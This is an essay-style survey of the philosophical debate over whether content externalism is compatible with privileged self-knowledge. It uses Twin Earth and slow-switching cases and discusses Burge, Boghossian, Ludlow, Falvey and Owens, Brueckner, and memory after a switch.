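On Gibbons's account, the first-order thought can come before the judgment about it. He proposes that part of what makes a thought conscious is that it causes the person to believe that she is having it. This second-order belief is usually not conscious, so it does not have to cause a further belief about itself, and there is no regress. The belief also inherits its content from the thought that causes it. When Oscar consciously thinks that water is wet, the thought causes him to believe that he is thinking that water is wet, and the concept of water in that belief comes from the thought.

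Gibbons makes a similar point about action. A man who walks around the kitchen opening cupboards may be looking for water even if there is none in the house. His behavior counts as looking for water because a desire for water causes it in the right way. He doesn't have to study his behavior to find out what he is looking for. If Oscar's desire is for twin water, then he is looking for twin water.

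Many externalists say that the surroundings fix the content of both the first-order thought and the judgment about it. Gibbons thinks this leaves open whether the surroundings might fix the two contents separately, in which case Oscar would need some assurance that they had fixed them in the same way. If the thought itself passes on its content to the judgment, the two contents cannot differ. A thought about H2O will cause a belief that he is thinking about H2O, and the same goes for XYZ.

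This answers Boghossian's objection about thoughts that have just passed, since the belief can come a moment after the thought and still get its content from that thought. It also covers the content of wants and fears. The belief "I want the water to boil" can get its concepts of water and boiling from the desire for the water to boil. But it cannot get the concept of wanting from that desire, because that concept is not part of what the person wants. Gibbons admits that he has no account of how people know which attitude they have.

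The match between thought and judgment is less secure in Gibbons's cases than in Burge's. Burge's judgment contains the thought, so logic guarantees the match. For Gibbons, the two match only if the thought causes the belief about it in the right way, and he does not say exactly what that way is. If a neuroscientist implanted the belief "I want water" directly, the person would not thereby have a conscious desire, and the belief would not inherit its content from one. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who also explains consciousness in terms of thoughts about thoughts, denies that a thought has to cause the thought about it.

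### Entitlement and critical reasoning

Burge gave an account of the other cases in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996). An entitlement, in his sense, is a warrant for a belief that a person can have without understanding the warrant or being able to state it. For example, a child is entitled to believe what she sees even if she can't explain why vision is reliable. Burge argues that people are entitled to many judgments about their own attitudes because critical reasoning depends on those judgments. In critical reasoning, people think about their reasons as reasons and assess whether they are good.

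Suppose a juror concludes that her belief that the defendant is guilty rests on bad evidence. If her conclusion is reasonable, she immediately has a reason to give up the belief or look for better grounds. Sorgiovanni (2019) explains in *The Agential Point of View* that the same does not hold when the juror reviews someone else's beliefs. She may reasonably judge that another juror should change his mind and still be mistaken about what he believes, in which case he may have nothing to change. If she knew her own beliefs only by observation, she could be reasonable and mistaken about them too. Her criticism would then give her a reason to revise a belief only if she happened to have identified it correctly. Burge thinks this can't always be the case, since people do reason critically, and he concludes that some of their self-knowledge does not come from observation.

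Brie Gertler objects that how the juror knows her belief is a separate question from how her reasons affect it. Realizing that the evidence is weak might remove the belief at once, even if she had discovered the belief by observing herself. Sorgiovanni replies that a belief can disappear promptly without the connection Burge has in mind. If the juror had reasonably but wrongly identified her belief, her conclusion would not give her a reason to change what she actually believed.

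Burge also holds that authoritative self-knowledge is immune to brute error. In *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, a brute error is one that a person can make without any cognitive or rational deficiency. Someone with excellent eyesight makes a brute error when a trick of the light misleads her. If Oscar used his concept of twin water to report the belief about his grandmother's house, his mistake would seem to be a brute error, since he has been neither careless nor irrational. Burge therefore needs a way to rule it out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later explanation relies on a form of memory that preserves a content for later use. The claim that Oscar's entitlement survives a switch then depends partly on whether his memory does this.

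The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that Burge may have the order of explanation backwards. Perhaps critical reasoning can use self-ascriptions because people are already entitled to them, rather than people being entitled to them because critical reasoning needs them. Peacocke's order seems more plausible. A court needs reliable witnesses, but that need does not make them reliable. If we know that the court's verdicts are sound, we can infer that its witnesses were reliable, but we still have to explain why they were. Burge's argument may likewise show that people are entitled to their self-ascriptions without explaining where that entitlement comes from.

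Peacocke looks for the source of the entitlement in the conscious attitude itself. *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* gives his example of someone asked who she believes was prime minister in 1956. She recalls a name, and her conscious recollection gives her a reason to judge that she has the belief. Peacocke also argues that the concepts in the original thought occur again in the self-ascription. This would explain why Oscar gets the content right, much as inheritance does for Gibbons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge has since broadened his account, and in work from 2011 he no longer derives the whole entitlement from critical reasoning.

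### Whether a judgment that cannot be false is knowledge

A belief that could not be false may still not be knowledge. Someone who guesses that 1,009 is prime has such a belief, since 1,009 is necessarily prime, but she doesn't know that it is. Anthony Brueckner and others have argued that Oscar's self-verifying judgments may not be knowledge either. Boghossian thinks they are not, because Oscar cannot rule out that his thought is about the other liquid and because he will not know tomorrow what he supposedly knows today. Burge, by contrast, says that the traveler is "right and as fully justified as ever".

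One reply depends on what else the person would have believed. The woman who guessed about 1,009 might just as easily have guessed that 1,007 is prime, which is false, since 1,007 is 19 times 53. Gibbons gives the example of seeing a real duck on a pond that also has decoys. You don't know that you are looking at a duck if the decoys are so lifelike that you would have taken one for a duck. But if they are crude and you would have recognized one as a decoy, you do know, even if you have never considered the possibility of decoys. Gibbons thinks Oscar is like the person who would have recognized a decoy, because if Oscar had thought about the other liquid, he would have correctly believed that he was thinking about it. So he is right because of how his self-ascriptions arise, not by luck.

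This reply will not satisfy everyone, because it makes knowledge depend on reliability. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian describes Sam, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Sam believes that the president is in New York, although all the news reports place him in Washington. The reports are part of a hoax and Sam is right, but his belief still seems unreasonable from his own point of view. Oscar, unlike Sam, has no evidence against his self-ascription, and he could work out by reflection alone that it must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg and Parent have suggested that a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the person is aware that it is self-verifying as she makes it. That would answer the worry about Sam, but if knowledge required such awareness, people who had never thought about the matter would not know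 what they were thinking.

Burge does not require this awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for Burge, some contents, such as "I am thinking" and "2 + 2 = 4", are reasons for themselves, so anyone who understands one is justified in believing it. The Stanford entry instead describes the warrant for self-verifying judgments as entitlement. The two descriptions need not conflict, since Burge holds that anyone with a justification for a belief is also entitled to it. On either description, Oscar's warrant does not depend on luck, unlike the correctness of the guess about 1,009.

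Another objection, from the philosopher Quassim Cassam, has suggested that the victim of a slow switch may not understand his own thought well enough to know it. Oscar certainly doesn't know the chemical composition of the liquid he is thinking about. But if that ignorance kept him from knowing his own thought, then nobody on Earth in 1750 would have known what they were thinking when they thought that water is wet.

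## Whether knowing a thought requires telling it apart from its twin

Oscar's self-ascriptions may all be true, but he cannot tell by reflection whether the thought he ascribes to himself is about water or twin water. Boghossian argued in 1989 that this inability can keep him from knowing what he is thinking. Boghossian took a principle that philosophers had worked out for perception and applied it to thoughts.

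### Henry and the barns

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard illustration in 1976. Henry is driving through the country and sees a barn a short way off in good light. He believes that it is a barn, and most people would say that he knows it. Now suppose the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, but Henry happens to be looking at a real barn. His eyesight is as good as before and his belief is still true, but he no longer seems to know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a façade.

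A relevant alternative is a possibility that a person must be able to rule out in order to know something. Henry does not have to rule out façades in ordinary countryside, even though someone could have built one there. He does have to rule them out in the district full of façades, even if he has never heard of them. In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix grants that the notion of relevance is vague and asks whether the façades would still matter if they all stood two miles away.

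Burge had treated the traveler's switches as a bare possibility. A person can know by looking that there is water in a glass, he said, without being able to tell water from every imaginable counterfeit. Boghossian agreed that a bare possibility is harmless, so he made the switches real. In his version Twin Earth exists, and someone shuttles the traveler back and forth, leaving him on each planet long enough to acquire the local concepts. The philosopher Ted Warfield later set out the argument in numbered steps, which run as follows when applied to Oscar:

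1. To know by introspection that he is thinking that water is wet, Oscar must be able to tell this thought by introspection from every relevant alternative.
2. He cannot tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by introspection.
3. If someone is really moving him between the planets, a twin-water thought is a relevant alternative to a water thought.
4. So Oscar does not know by introspection that he is thinking that water is wet.

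Boghossian adds that Oscar could rule out the twin thought only by reasoning from evidence about his surroundings. He has no such evidence, and even if he did, his conclusion would not be armchair knowledge. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, stresses that Boghossian nonetheless took self-knowledge for granted and wanted to understand how anyone could have it if externalism is true.

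### What follows if nobody is switching the traveler

Warfield replied in 1992 that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The third premise covers only the case in which the switches are real, so all that follows is that *if* someone is switching Oscar, he does not know by introspection what he is thinking. The argument does not show that people who aren't being switched lack this knowledge. Similarly, a driver in the district of façades doesn't know that he sees a barn, but nobody concludes that eyesight never gives anyone knowledge of barns. According to Warfield, the argument therefore shows only that people can lack self-knowledge if externalism is true, not that they must.

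The reply raises a problem for Descartes's view that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else. If a real switch would take away Oscar's knowledge of his thoughts, then some facts about the outside world can remove knowledge that Descartes thought was safe from the demon. Goldberg raised this worry in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Parent's answer, that whether someone "knows what" he is thinking depends on the purpose of the question. If a skeptic challenges Oscar to produce one thing he knows for certain, he can say, "I am thinking that water is wet." But saying this isn't enough if the purpose is to find out which of two liquids he has in mind. Parent's answer saves some of what Descartes wanted, though Descartes presumably expected to know which thought he was certain of having.

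Another worry is that knowledge is no longer armchair knowledge if it depends on the absence of switches. The philosopher Hamid Vahid, whose 2003 paper Gallegos discusses, distinguishes two ways a belief can depend on experience. It depends positively if experience helps justify it, and negatively if different experiences would have undermined it. A mathematician who proves a theorem in her head would lose her knowledge if several reliable colleagues told her the proof was wrong. Her knowledge depends negatively on what they say, but she did not get it by consulting them. Vahid thinks Oscar's knowledge of his own thoughts depends on the world only in this negative way.

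Some compatibilists accept contextualism, the view that the conversation, as well as the surroundings, determines which alternatives are relevant. A look out of the window is ordinarily enough for someone to know that it is raining, but not in a discussion of whether life is a dream, because the skeptic has raised the standard. Similarly, people usually know what they are thinking but may stop counting as knowing it while they discuss slow switching. Boghossian would not accept this, since he holds that "epistemic relevance is not a subjective concept". For him, the twin thought is relevant because of what is happening to Oscar, whatever anyone is talking about.

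### Chicory, pragmatism and cola

Warfield's reply matters less if switches happen all the time. Peter Ludlow argued in 1995 that they do, because people are always moving between groups that attach different meanings to the same words. He gives the examples of "chicory" and "endive", which British and American speakers use differently, and "pragmatism", which different circles of philosophers use for doctrines that are only superficially similar. A philosopher who moves between these circles might end up with beliefs about a different doctrine without noticing.

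Ludlow's argument is meant to apply even to concepts that have never switched. Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, explains this with Ludlow's comparison to counterfeit coins. Where forged coins are common, a forgery is a relevant alternative even for a shopper who has only genuine ones. Keith Butler, who developed the argument in 1997, writes that "circumstances that tend to occur give rise to relevant alternatives". If concepts often switch, a person would have to rule out a switch before she could know the content of any thought.

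Ludlow's examples are probably not slow switches. Suppose a philosopher trained in one circle spends two days at another circle's conference. If she goes on using "pragmatism" as her teachers did, she misunderstands some of the talks, much as Oscar is wrong about the glass on his first morning, but the content of her thoughts stays the same. If she means by the word whatever the other speakers mean, the content of her thoughts may change as soon as she arrives, which would be a quick switch. She is in the traveler's position only if she takes a job among the new circle, stays for years and never notices that the word's meaning has changed. This could happen, but a philosopher would probably notice, because philosophers often argue about definitions.

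Ludlow could answer that the speed of the change does not matter, because a quick change would threaten self-knowledge just as much if it were common and went unnoticed. But externalists usually deny that contents change in a quick switch, so he would need some other reason to think they do.

In Butler's version of the chicory example, an American with only a partial grasp of the word settles in Britain. She defers to local experts, and Butler concludes that her concept has switched because she has changed communities. Jackman disagrees. She would let an Englishman correct her about chicory only because she doesn't know that English and American usage differ, and he thinks that deferring for this reason is not enough to change her concept. It might change if she often talked about chicory in England and never again in North America. If she kept going back and forth, the word's reference would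 probably become indeterminate, a result that Jackman draws from Evans's account of names. This is also a problem for Boghossian's example, because the constant shuttling that makes the twin thought a relevant alternative may also keep the traveler's concept from ever settling on one liquid.

Another of Butler's examples does not depend on how other people talk. Suppose a company sells a slightly different cola in Europe than in the United States, and ordinary drinkers cannot taste the difference. Butler argues that someone who has spent years on both continents would have two concepts without knowing it, one for each drink. When she thinks "colas taste good", she could not say which concept she is using. He thinks the same is true of beers, pizzas and flowers. Jackman replies that a brand name refers to what a certain company makes, so a rival's copy would not be the same cola even if the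 formula were identical, and the company's own cola remains the same brand when the recipe varies. A switch would require two unrelated companies to have chosen the same name by chance, which rarely happens.

Frequent switching might also prevent words from referring to particular kinds. Sarah Sawyer, whom Mulnix quotes, suggests that in a world where look-alikes were commonplace, a word like "water" might describe whatever has the familiar appearance. It would then apply to both liquids, and moving between them would not change what the word applies to. Ludlow therefore needs switches to be common enough that people have to take them seriously, but not so common that words stop distinguishing the kinds. Both conditions can hold, since forged coins are common enough in some places to be a nuisance, yet the word "coin" has not come to cover them.

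The comparison with coins also implies that the threat is limited. A shopkeeper who keeps finding forged pound coins should check pound coins, but he has no new reason to check pennies. Similarly, confusion over "chicory" and "pragmatism" gives people some reason to be careful about plants they have never learned to identify and doctrines they know only by name. It gives them little reason to doubt what they are thinking when they think about water, because an American who moves to Britain finds the same liquid there under the same name.

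### Near and distant possibilities

In 1997 Warfield answered that the frequency of switches does not affect the main question. Even if Ludlow is right that people in the actual world cannot know their thoughts by introspection, externalism and armchair self-knowledge could both be true in another possible world. Two claims are incompatible only if there is no possible world in which both hold, so a world with externalism and no unnoticed switches would be enough to refute incompatibilism.

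Mulnix reports that Ludlow replied the same year that compatibilism must be rejected if the conflict arises in any nearby world, meaning one that differs only slightly from ours. Mulnix agrees, and holds that a belief loses its justification if things could easily have gone differently without the person being able to tell. Façades just over the hill might undermine Henry's knowledge even if there were none on his own road.

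Warfield is right about the word "incompatible". He needs only a possible world, however distant, in which nobody ever switches, so Ludlow's point about nearby worlds does not affect his argument. But few people would care much about this result on its own, because someone who defends armchair self-knowledge usually means that she and her readers have it, not just that the inhabitants of some distant world could. To assess that claim, we need evidence about how often people switch, and the examples of chicory and cola are not strong evidence.

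### The patient who accepts correction

Jackman also replies to philosophers who reject externalism in order to save self-knowledge, arguing that they face the same difficulty in a worse form. His example is Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert. An externalist says that Bert had the concept of arthritis all along and was wrong about his thigh. An opponent of externalism typically says that Bert had an idiosyncratic concept that also covered ailments in the thigh, and that he acquired the standard concept when the doctor corrected him.

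If the opponent is right, Bert's concept changed in the consulting room and he didn't notice. If asked a minute later, he would say that he used to believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. On the opponent's account, he instead had a true belief about something else, so he is wrong about his own recent thoughts even though he has forgotten nothing. Boghossian had asked whether the traveler's poor knowledge of his past thoughts shows that he never knew them, and Jackman asks the opponent the same question about Bert.

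Such cases would be far more common than journeys to Twin Earth. Most people will accept correction from an expert on most of the words they use, and experts are always nearby. The reasoning about counterfeit coins would then make the corrected concept a relevant alternative even for people nobody has corrected. Jackman adds that an externalist can at least explain why Oscar, the traveler, is mistaken, since he does not know that his surroundings have changed. Bert has no mistaken belief about his surroundings to explain his error.

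The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami answers externalism by arguing that people who accept correction see themselves as having spoken in a way that made them hard to understand, rather than as having held a false belief. Jackman finds this psychologically implausible, and Burge's patient certainly doesn't react this way. A better answer might be that Bert's concept was always something like "the disease that doctors call arthritis". This concept depends only on what is in Bert's head, and it doesn't change when he learns more about what doctors say. But it would make his belief partly about doctors, and it isn't obvious that a man with sore wrists is thinking about doctors.

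If Jackman is right, giving up externalism may not help, at least for an opponent who thinks that concepts change under correction. But he still has not shown that Oscar knows what he is thinking.

### Knowing a content and comparing two

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens argued in 1994 that the discrimination argument confuses two kinds of knowledge. One is a person's knowledge of the content of her present thought, which is direct and not inferred from her surroundings. The other, which philosophers call comparative knowledge, is knowledge of whether any two of her thoughts have the same content. Falvey and Owens hold that externalism rules out armchair comparative knowledge but not armchair knowledge of content. After a switch, Oscar knows that he is thinking that twin water is wet, but he does not know by reflection whether this is what he used to think on Earth.

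They add that people lack comparative knowledge even without slow switching. "Cilantro" and "coriander" can name the same herb, and a cook may use both words for years without realizing that they do. If the words express the same concept, she has two thoughts with the same content and cannot tell by reflection that they are the same, even though her surroundings have not changed. Gibbons makes a similar point about ordinary objects. A person can know that one sample is water and that another is H2O without knowing that they are samples of the same stuff.

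Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, is not convinced by the examples. He imagines Andrew, who thinks that "physician" means the same as "physicist" and judges that his thought "Mary is a physician" differs in content from his thought "Mary is a doctor". Moya thinks Andrew is right, because the two thoughts do differ, and only a very crude externalist would say otherwise. If so, Andrew has the comparative knowledge he was supposed to lack.

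Andrew may be too easy a case, since he has the wrong profession in mind. The cook makes no such mistake. She can buy the herb under either name and chop it correctly, and she would accept correction from a botanist. On Burge's view, a man can have beliefs about arthritis while thinking it spreads to the thigh, so an externalist of his kind seems to have little reason to deny that the cook has one concept under two names. A philosopher who counts contents more finely will say she has two concepts, because she might accept "cilantro is tasty" and reject "coriander is tasty". The example will therefore persuade only readers who already agree about how to count concepts.

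### What the traveler would have believed instead

Distinguishing two items of knowledge is not enough to answer the argument, because Boghossian could grant the distinction and still insist that a person must be able to tell a thought from its relevant alternatives before she can know even its content. Falvey and Owens therefore look at what ruling out an alternative involves. Henry fails to know because, if he had been looking at a façade, he would still have believed that it was a barn. Falvey and Owens argue that nothing similar holds of a person's belief about her own thought.

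Their example is Susan, who goes through the same switches as Boghossian's traveler. Suppose that on Earth she believes that she is thinking that water is a liquid. If she were on Twin Earth with Twin Earth concepts, she would be thinking that twin water is a liquid. She could not then believe that she was thinking that water is a liquid, because her belief takes its content from the same surroundings as the thought. Her belief would change along with the fact it is about. The table compares this with some cases in which the belief does not change.

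| Belief | Suppose instead that | The person would then believe | Mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry: "That is a barn" | It is a façade | That is a barn | Yes |
| Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches: "That is an elm" | It is a beech | That is an elm | Yes |
| Oscar: "I am thinking that water is wet" | He is thinking that twin water is wet | I am thinking that twin water is wet | No |
| Oscar: "My 'water' thoughts have always had the same content" | Their content changed after the move | Their content has always been the same | Yes |

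The last two rows show why the distinction between content and comparison matters, since Oscar passes the test when he says what he is thinking but fails the same test when he says that he has always thought it.

Moya uses the elms and beeches to argue for the opposite conclusion. Someone who cannot tell the trees apart does not know that she is looking at an elm, even if all her judgments are right. He thinks the traveler likewise does not know what he is thinking, because if the thought were about twin water, the traveler would still believe, mistakenly, that it had the content it has now. Moya seems to confuse the traveler's words with the belief they express. On Twin Earth the traveler would still say "I am thinking that water quenches thirst", but those words would express a different belief, which would be true. Moya's description fits the comparison in the last row, which Falvey and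 Owens have already conceded.

Boghossian also said that the traveler must reason his way to a conclusion about his thought. Gibbons replies that ruling out an alternative doesn't require reasoning. In his example of the duck and the crude decoys, the observer does no reasoning and still knows what she sees. Her knowledge depends on whether she would have gone wrong, and she doesn't need to know that she wouldn't have.

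Gallegos reports that Mahmoud Morvarid considers a stricter reading of "rule out", on which a person's evidence must be incompatible with every relevant alternative. Suppose the identical twins Judy and Trudy live in Oscar's neighborhood, and he sees Judy sitting on a chair. Morvarid thinks Oscar knows that she is sitting on a chair, even though everything would look the same to him if Trudy were there. On another stricter reading, a person must be able to tell the actual situation from the alternative. Here Morvarid has Oscar introduce the name "Sara" for whoever is sitting on the chair. Oscar then knows that if there is a girl on the chair, she is Sara. He knows this without being able to tell Judy from Trudy, so the requirement is too strict.

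Both examples resemble Oscar's knowledge of his thoughts and show what is unsatisfying about it. Oscar can be sure that the girl on the chair is Sara because of the way he introduced the name. But if someone asks him which of the neighbors is sitting there, he does not know. A critic can say that this is the question we care about when we ask whether someone knows what he is thinking.

Moya calls the reply from Falvey and Owens "too cheap a victory", and the complaint has some merit even if his argument about elms fails. If Henry's word "barn" at once came to mean "façade" whenever he drove into a district of façades, he would never again be wrong when he said "that's a barn", but nobody would praise his eyesight. Oscar's self-ascriptions stay true for a similar reason, since their content changes with the thought. This counts against them if self-knowledge is supposed to be a kind of inner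 eyesight, but not if it is supposed to keep a person from being wrong about her present thought, which it does perfectly well.

### Brueckner's objection

Anthony Brueckner gave an argument in 1990 that does not require anyone to be switched. It therefore cannot be answered by pointing out that switches are rare. Jackman quotes it, and its steps are these:

1. If Oscar knows that he is thinking that some water is dripping, then he knows that he is not thinking, instead, that some twin water is dripping.
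2. He does not know that he is not thinking that twin water is dripping, because if he were on Twin Earth thinking so, everything would seem exactly as it does now.
3. So he does not know that he is thinking that some water is dripping.

The first step relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, knows or can come to know the other. Some philosophers, following Fred Dretske, reject closure. They would say that Henry, in ordinary countryside, can know he sees a barn without knowing he does not see a façade. Rejecting closure blocks Brueckner's argument, but it allows a person to say "that's a barn, though for all I know it's a façade", which sounds like a contradiction.

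Jackman answers that he knows his parents when he sees them, even though he could not tell them from their doubles on Twin Earth if someone swapped them. He does not have to rule out the doubles because there are none, or none within reach. The example is persuasive, but it leaves open which step of the argument is wrong. If he knows that the people in the room are not doubles, the second step fails for parents and perhaps for thoughts. If he does not know this, he has to give up closure.

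A compatibilist does better to attack the second step directly, as Falvey and Owens do. That step moves from "it would seem the same" to "he doesn't know". Suppose that Oscar, who has never left Earth, reads Putnam and learns to use "twin water" for a liquid that looks like water but is a different compound. He thinks "I am thinking about water, not twin water", and he is right. If he had grown up on Twin Earth and read Putnam there, he would have had a thought in the same words, and everything would have seemed the same to him, as Brueckner says. But his word "water" would have referred to XYZ and his "twin water" to some other liquid, so he would have been right again.

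Oscar does not learn any chemistry this way. He can be sure that he is not thinking about what he calls twin water, but he cannot infer from this whether the liquid in his taps is H2O or XYZ, because his words would have been true in either case. The reply will not persuade anyone who finds the tracking test too easy to pass, and it does not address the case of a traveler who has learned that he himself has been switched.

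### An incompatibilist's terms

Mulnix thinks compatibilists succeed only by requiring too little for self-knowledge. On her view, self-knowledge is a separate mental state from the thought it is about. It can be mistaken, but there is a presumption in its favor, and either something internal to the person or a reliable process of introspection justifies it.

Mulnix compares two pairs of people who think about what they call water. In the first pair, Bill lives on Earth and Phil lives on Twin Earth, while in the second, both live on Earth. Within each pair, Bill and Phil match internally, including in whatever goes on when they introspect. Yet they ascribe different thoughts to themselves in the first pair and the same thought in the second. Only the liquid accounts for the difference, so nothing Bill can find within himself settles which thought he has. She argues that if justification has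 to come from inside, Bill's inner state would have to rule out the false belief that he is thinking about twin water, which it cannot do because Phil's inner state is exactly the same.

A compatibilist can answer that there is no false belief to exclude. When Phil is in that inner state, he correctly believes that he is thinking about twin water, and on either planet the state comes with a true belief about what one is thinking. Mulnix will reply that a justification ought to favor one content over the other, and that introspection alone never does. Gibbons responds to this demand by holding that the thought itself justifies the belief about it by causing it, so a person does not need further evidence pointing to water rather than twin water.

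Mulnix accepts that if a reliable process is enough for justification, Bill's belief about his thought is initially justified. But she holds that real switches would make the twin thought a relevant alternative and so defeat the justification. She considers Burge's account the easiest to combine with externalism, but rejects it as both too strong and too weak. She finds it too strong because it leaves no room for error, but Burge rules out error only for a narrow class of judgments about a present thought. Her charge that the account is too weak is harder to dismiss, because matching contents do not ensure that a person knows she is having a thought at all. Mulnix quotes McKinsey's remark that nothing in the account rules out the episode being one of indigestion.

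Mulnix grants that if nobody switches Bill, the twin thought is not a relevant alternative and the conflict disappears. But she says other facts could still defeat Bill's knowledge of his thought, because introspection does not single out one content. She thinks this corrupts the ordinary idea of self-knowledge. Yet she has already allowed that self-knowledge can be fallible, and most of what people know can be defeated in some circumstances. So her objection must be that the wrong sort of fact can defeat self-knowledge, namely which liquid is in the rivers. This is close to Goldberg's worry about Descartes and the demon.

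Gallegos thinks a weak kind of self-knowledge is enough. He asks which of the six kinds of privileged access in William Alston's 1971 classification are compatible with Boghossian's remarks. Boghossian says that people can be wrong about their thoughts, fail to notice them, doubt them and accept correction about them, and that paying attention helps. According to Gallegos, these remarks allow only "self-warrant", which means that believing one has a certain thought is enough to justify the belief, though not to make it true. He concludes that Boghossian equivocates by assuming this weak access at the start and then demanding a stronger kind when he requires the traveler to rule out error.

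The charge does not seem fair. A person can rule out the relevant alternatives without being infallible. Henry satisfies the requirement in ordinary countryside, though he could still be wrong about a barn on another day. Gallegos also excludes one of Alston's candidates because it would make two people equally justified regardless of how much attention they paid to their thoughts. Self-warrant has the same result, since a careless person who believes that she is thinking about water would be as justified as a careful one.

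## What the traveler remembers from before the switch

On Earth, a week before the move, Oscar stood on a pier and thought that the water was cold. He also judged, correctly, that he was thinking this. Ten years later, on Twin Earth, he says, "On the pier I was thinking that the water was cold." Whether this is true, and whether he knows it, depends on what his word "water" refers to when he uses it to report an old thought. Burge's self-verifying judgments do not help here, because a judgment Oscar makes now cannot make it true that he had a certain thought ten years ago.

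Boghossian argued in 1989 that cases like this show something about the earlier time as well. If Oscar does not know now what he was thinking on the pier, he did not know it then either. Ludlow put the argument into four lines, which Kraay quotes. Applied to Oscar, they run as follows:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, then he still knows on Twin Earth whatever he knew on the pier.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
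3. On Twin Earth he does not know that he was thinking that the water was cold.
4. So he did not know it on the pier.

The first premise looks like a truism about memory, and the second is a stipulation, since nothing in the story damages Oscar's brain or makes him absent-minded. The third comes from the switch. Boghossian assumed the replacement view, on which Oscar no longer has the concept of water, so he cannot think that he was thinking about water, let alone know it. Boghossian's explanation for this is "not that he has forgotten, but that he never knew".

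This conclusion would be worse for Burge than the argument about relevant alternatives. Oscar's judgment on the pier could not have been false, and nobody had moved him yet. If he still lacked knowledge, then Burge's best examples of self-knowledge are not knowledge. Compatibilists have responded by rejecting each of the three premises in turn.

### Memories that follow the surroundings

Ludlow himself rejected the first premise. In 1995 he argued that a consistent externalist must say that a memory gets its content at the time of recollection. Oscar's present surroundings determine what his thoughts are about, and memories are thoughts with content, so those surroundings also determine what his memories are about. On this view, Oscar's sentence about the pier now means that he was thinking that *twin* water was cold. His memory works as well as before, but he can no longer use it to recall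 what he knew then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on externalism and self-knowledge mentions an argument for this view modeled on Putnam's. Oscar before his move and Twin Oscar, who has never left Twin Earth, could be the same inside and yet have memories about different liquids. This is plausible, but it does not show that *present* surroundings matter, because the twins' pasts differ too. Only a traveler has a past in one place and a present in another, and externalists disagree about his memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory sorts them into three groups. "Pastists" such as Burge hold that only the past surroundings count. "Presentists" such as Ludlow and Michael Tye hold that the present ones count too, which Tye supported with the sentence about gin. "Futurists", including Jackman, add the surroundings the person will enter later.

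Frank Hofmann objected that, on Ludlow's view, true memories turn false. In his last week on Earth, Oscar could have correctly reported what he had thought on the pier. After the switch, the same report is false because his words now refer to twin water, which he was not thinking about then. Hofmann called memory of this kind "an empty, absurd faculty", since it could no longer bring back the thoughts a person once had.

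Ludlow replied that no single memory changes from true to false. A new memory with a different content replaces the old one, and the new memory may be completely reliable in the surroundings where it occurs. His example is someone who recalls on Earth that water is wet and, after a switch, recalls that twin water is wet. The second recollection seems no less reliable than the first.

Kraay points out that this example leaves out the earlier thought. Twin water is wet, but the person *was not thinking* that twin water is wet. The memory argument concerns what Oscar knows about his past thoughts, so only recollections of what he was thinking matter. Brueckner found another oddity in Ludlow's position. If Oscar remembers what he was thinking, then he presumably knows it, so the third premise is false rather than the first.

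Bernecker defended Ludlow in 1998. He argued that carrying an old content forward may be enough for memory but is not necessary for it, because memory's function is to provide information about past states "relative to the present environmental conditions". Kraay calls this "utterly implausible". He says that a book about water cannot be a book about twin water, and a thought about twin water cannot be a memory of Oscar's thought on the pier. It is also unclear what information Oscar would gain about his present conditions. The two planets seem the same to him, so he cannot learn how they differ by remembering.

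In 1999 Ludlow revised his claim to say that memory should provide information about the past that is *relevant* to current conditions, even if it is not strictly true. Suppose Oscar believed on Earth that people can drown in water. On Twin Earth, his memory will give him the belief that people can drown in twin water. Ludlow adds "and a good thing too!", because twin water is just as dangerous. He conceded that a traveler who remembers falling into twin water before the switch has a literally false belief.

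The drowning example explains why a traveler might never suffer from a shift in his memories, but it depends on the two liquids being alike in the relevant respect. A traveler who had learned at school that water is H2O would end up believing that twin water is H2O, which is false and could mislead him if he took up chemistry. The belief about drowning is also general, not a record of a particular episode, so it can remain true when its subject changes from one liquid to the other. But Oscar's sentence about the pier reports a single thought, so it becomes false if its content shifts.

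Kraay accepts that Ludlow's later position refutes the first premise. If the switch has taken away Oscar's concept of water, he can lose what he knew without forgetting it. But Kraay still rejects the position, because it would leave Oscar with no true memories of his old thoughts about water. Ludlow tried to soften this consequence by classifying thoughts both by what they refer to and by the role they play in Oscar's mind. The old and new thoughts differ in reference but play the same role, so memory fails only in part. Kraay replies that this amounts to saying that a false memory can be useful.

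Ludlow also suggested that the thought on the pier might have a water content relative to Earth and, at a later time, a twin-water content relative to Twin Earth. He accused Boghossian of tacitly assuming that a thought must keep the content it once had. Kraay answers that externalists let the content of *words* change over time but count a thought about water and a thought about twin water as different thoughts. It is also hard to see how moving Oscar to another planet could change what he had already thought on the pier.

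Both men later gave up the view they had defended in the 1990s. In *Memory and externalism*, Bernecker (2004) agreed with Burge, arguing that the content of a memory depends on the person's relations to his *past* surroundings. Ludlow, according to the Stanford entry on self-knowledge, came to think that a memory lasts through time and has stages with different contents. Oscar's memory of the pier would have an early stage about water and a late stage about twin water. On this view, one memory has not replaced another. But when Oscar speaks on Twin Earth, he presumably expresses the late stage, so his sentence would still be false.

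### Losing knowledge without forgetting

The first premise can fail even if Ludlow is wrong about memory. Gibbons observes that a person can know something only if they can think it. If a change in Oscar's concepts takes away his ability to think about water, it also takes away whatever he knew about his water thoughts. Boghossian overlooked this possibility when he said that Oscar must either have forgotten or never have known. Boghossian can stipulate that Oscar had no ordinary lapse of memory, but he cannot stipulate that Oscar's concepts stayed the same, because his third premise depends on their having changed.

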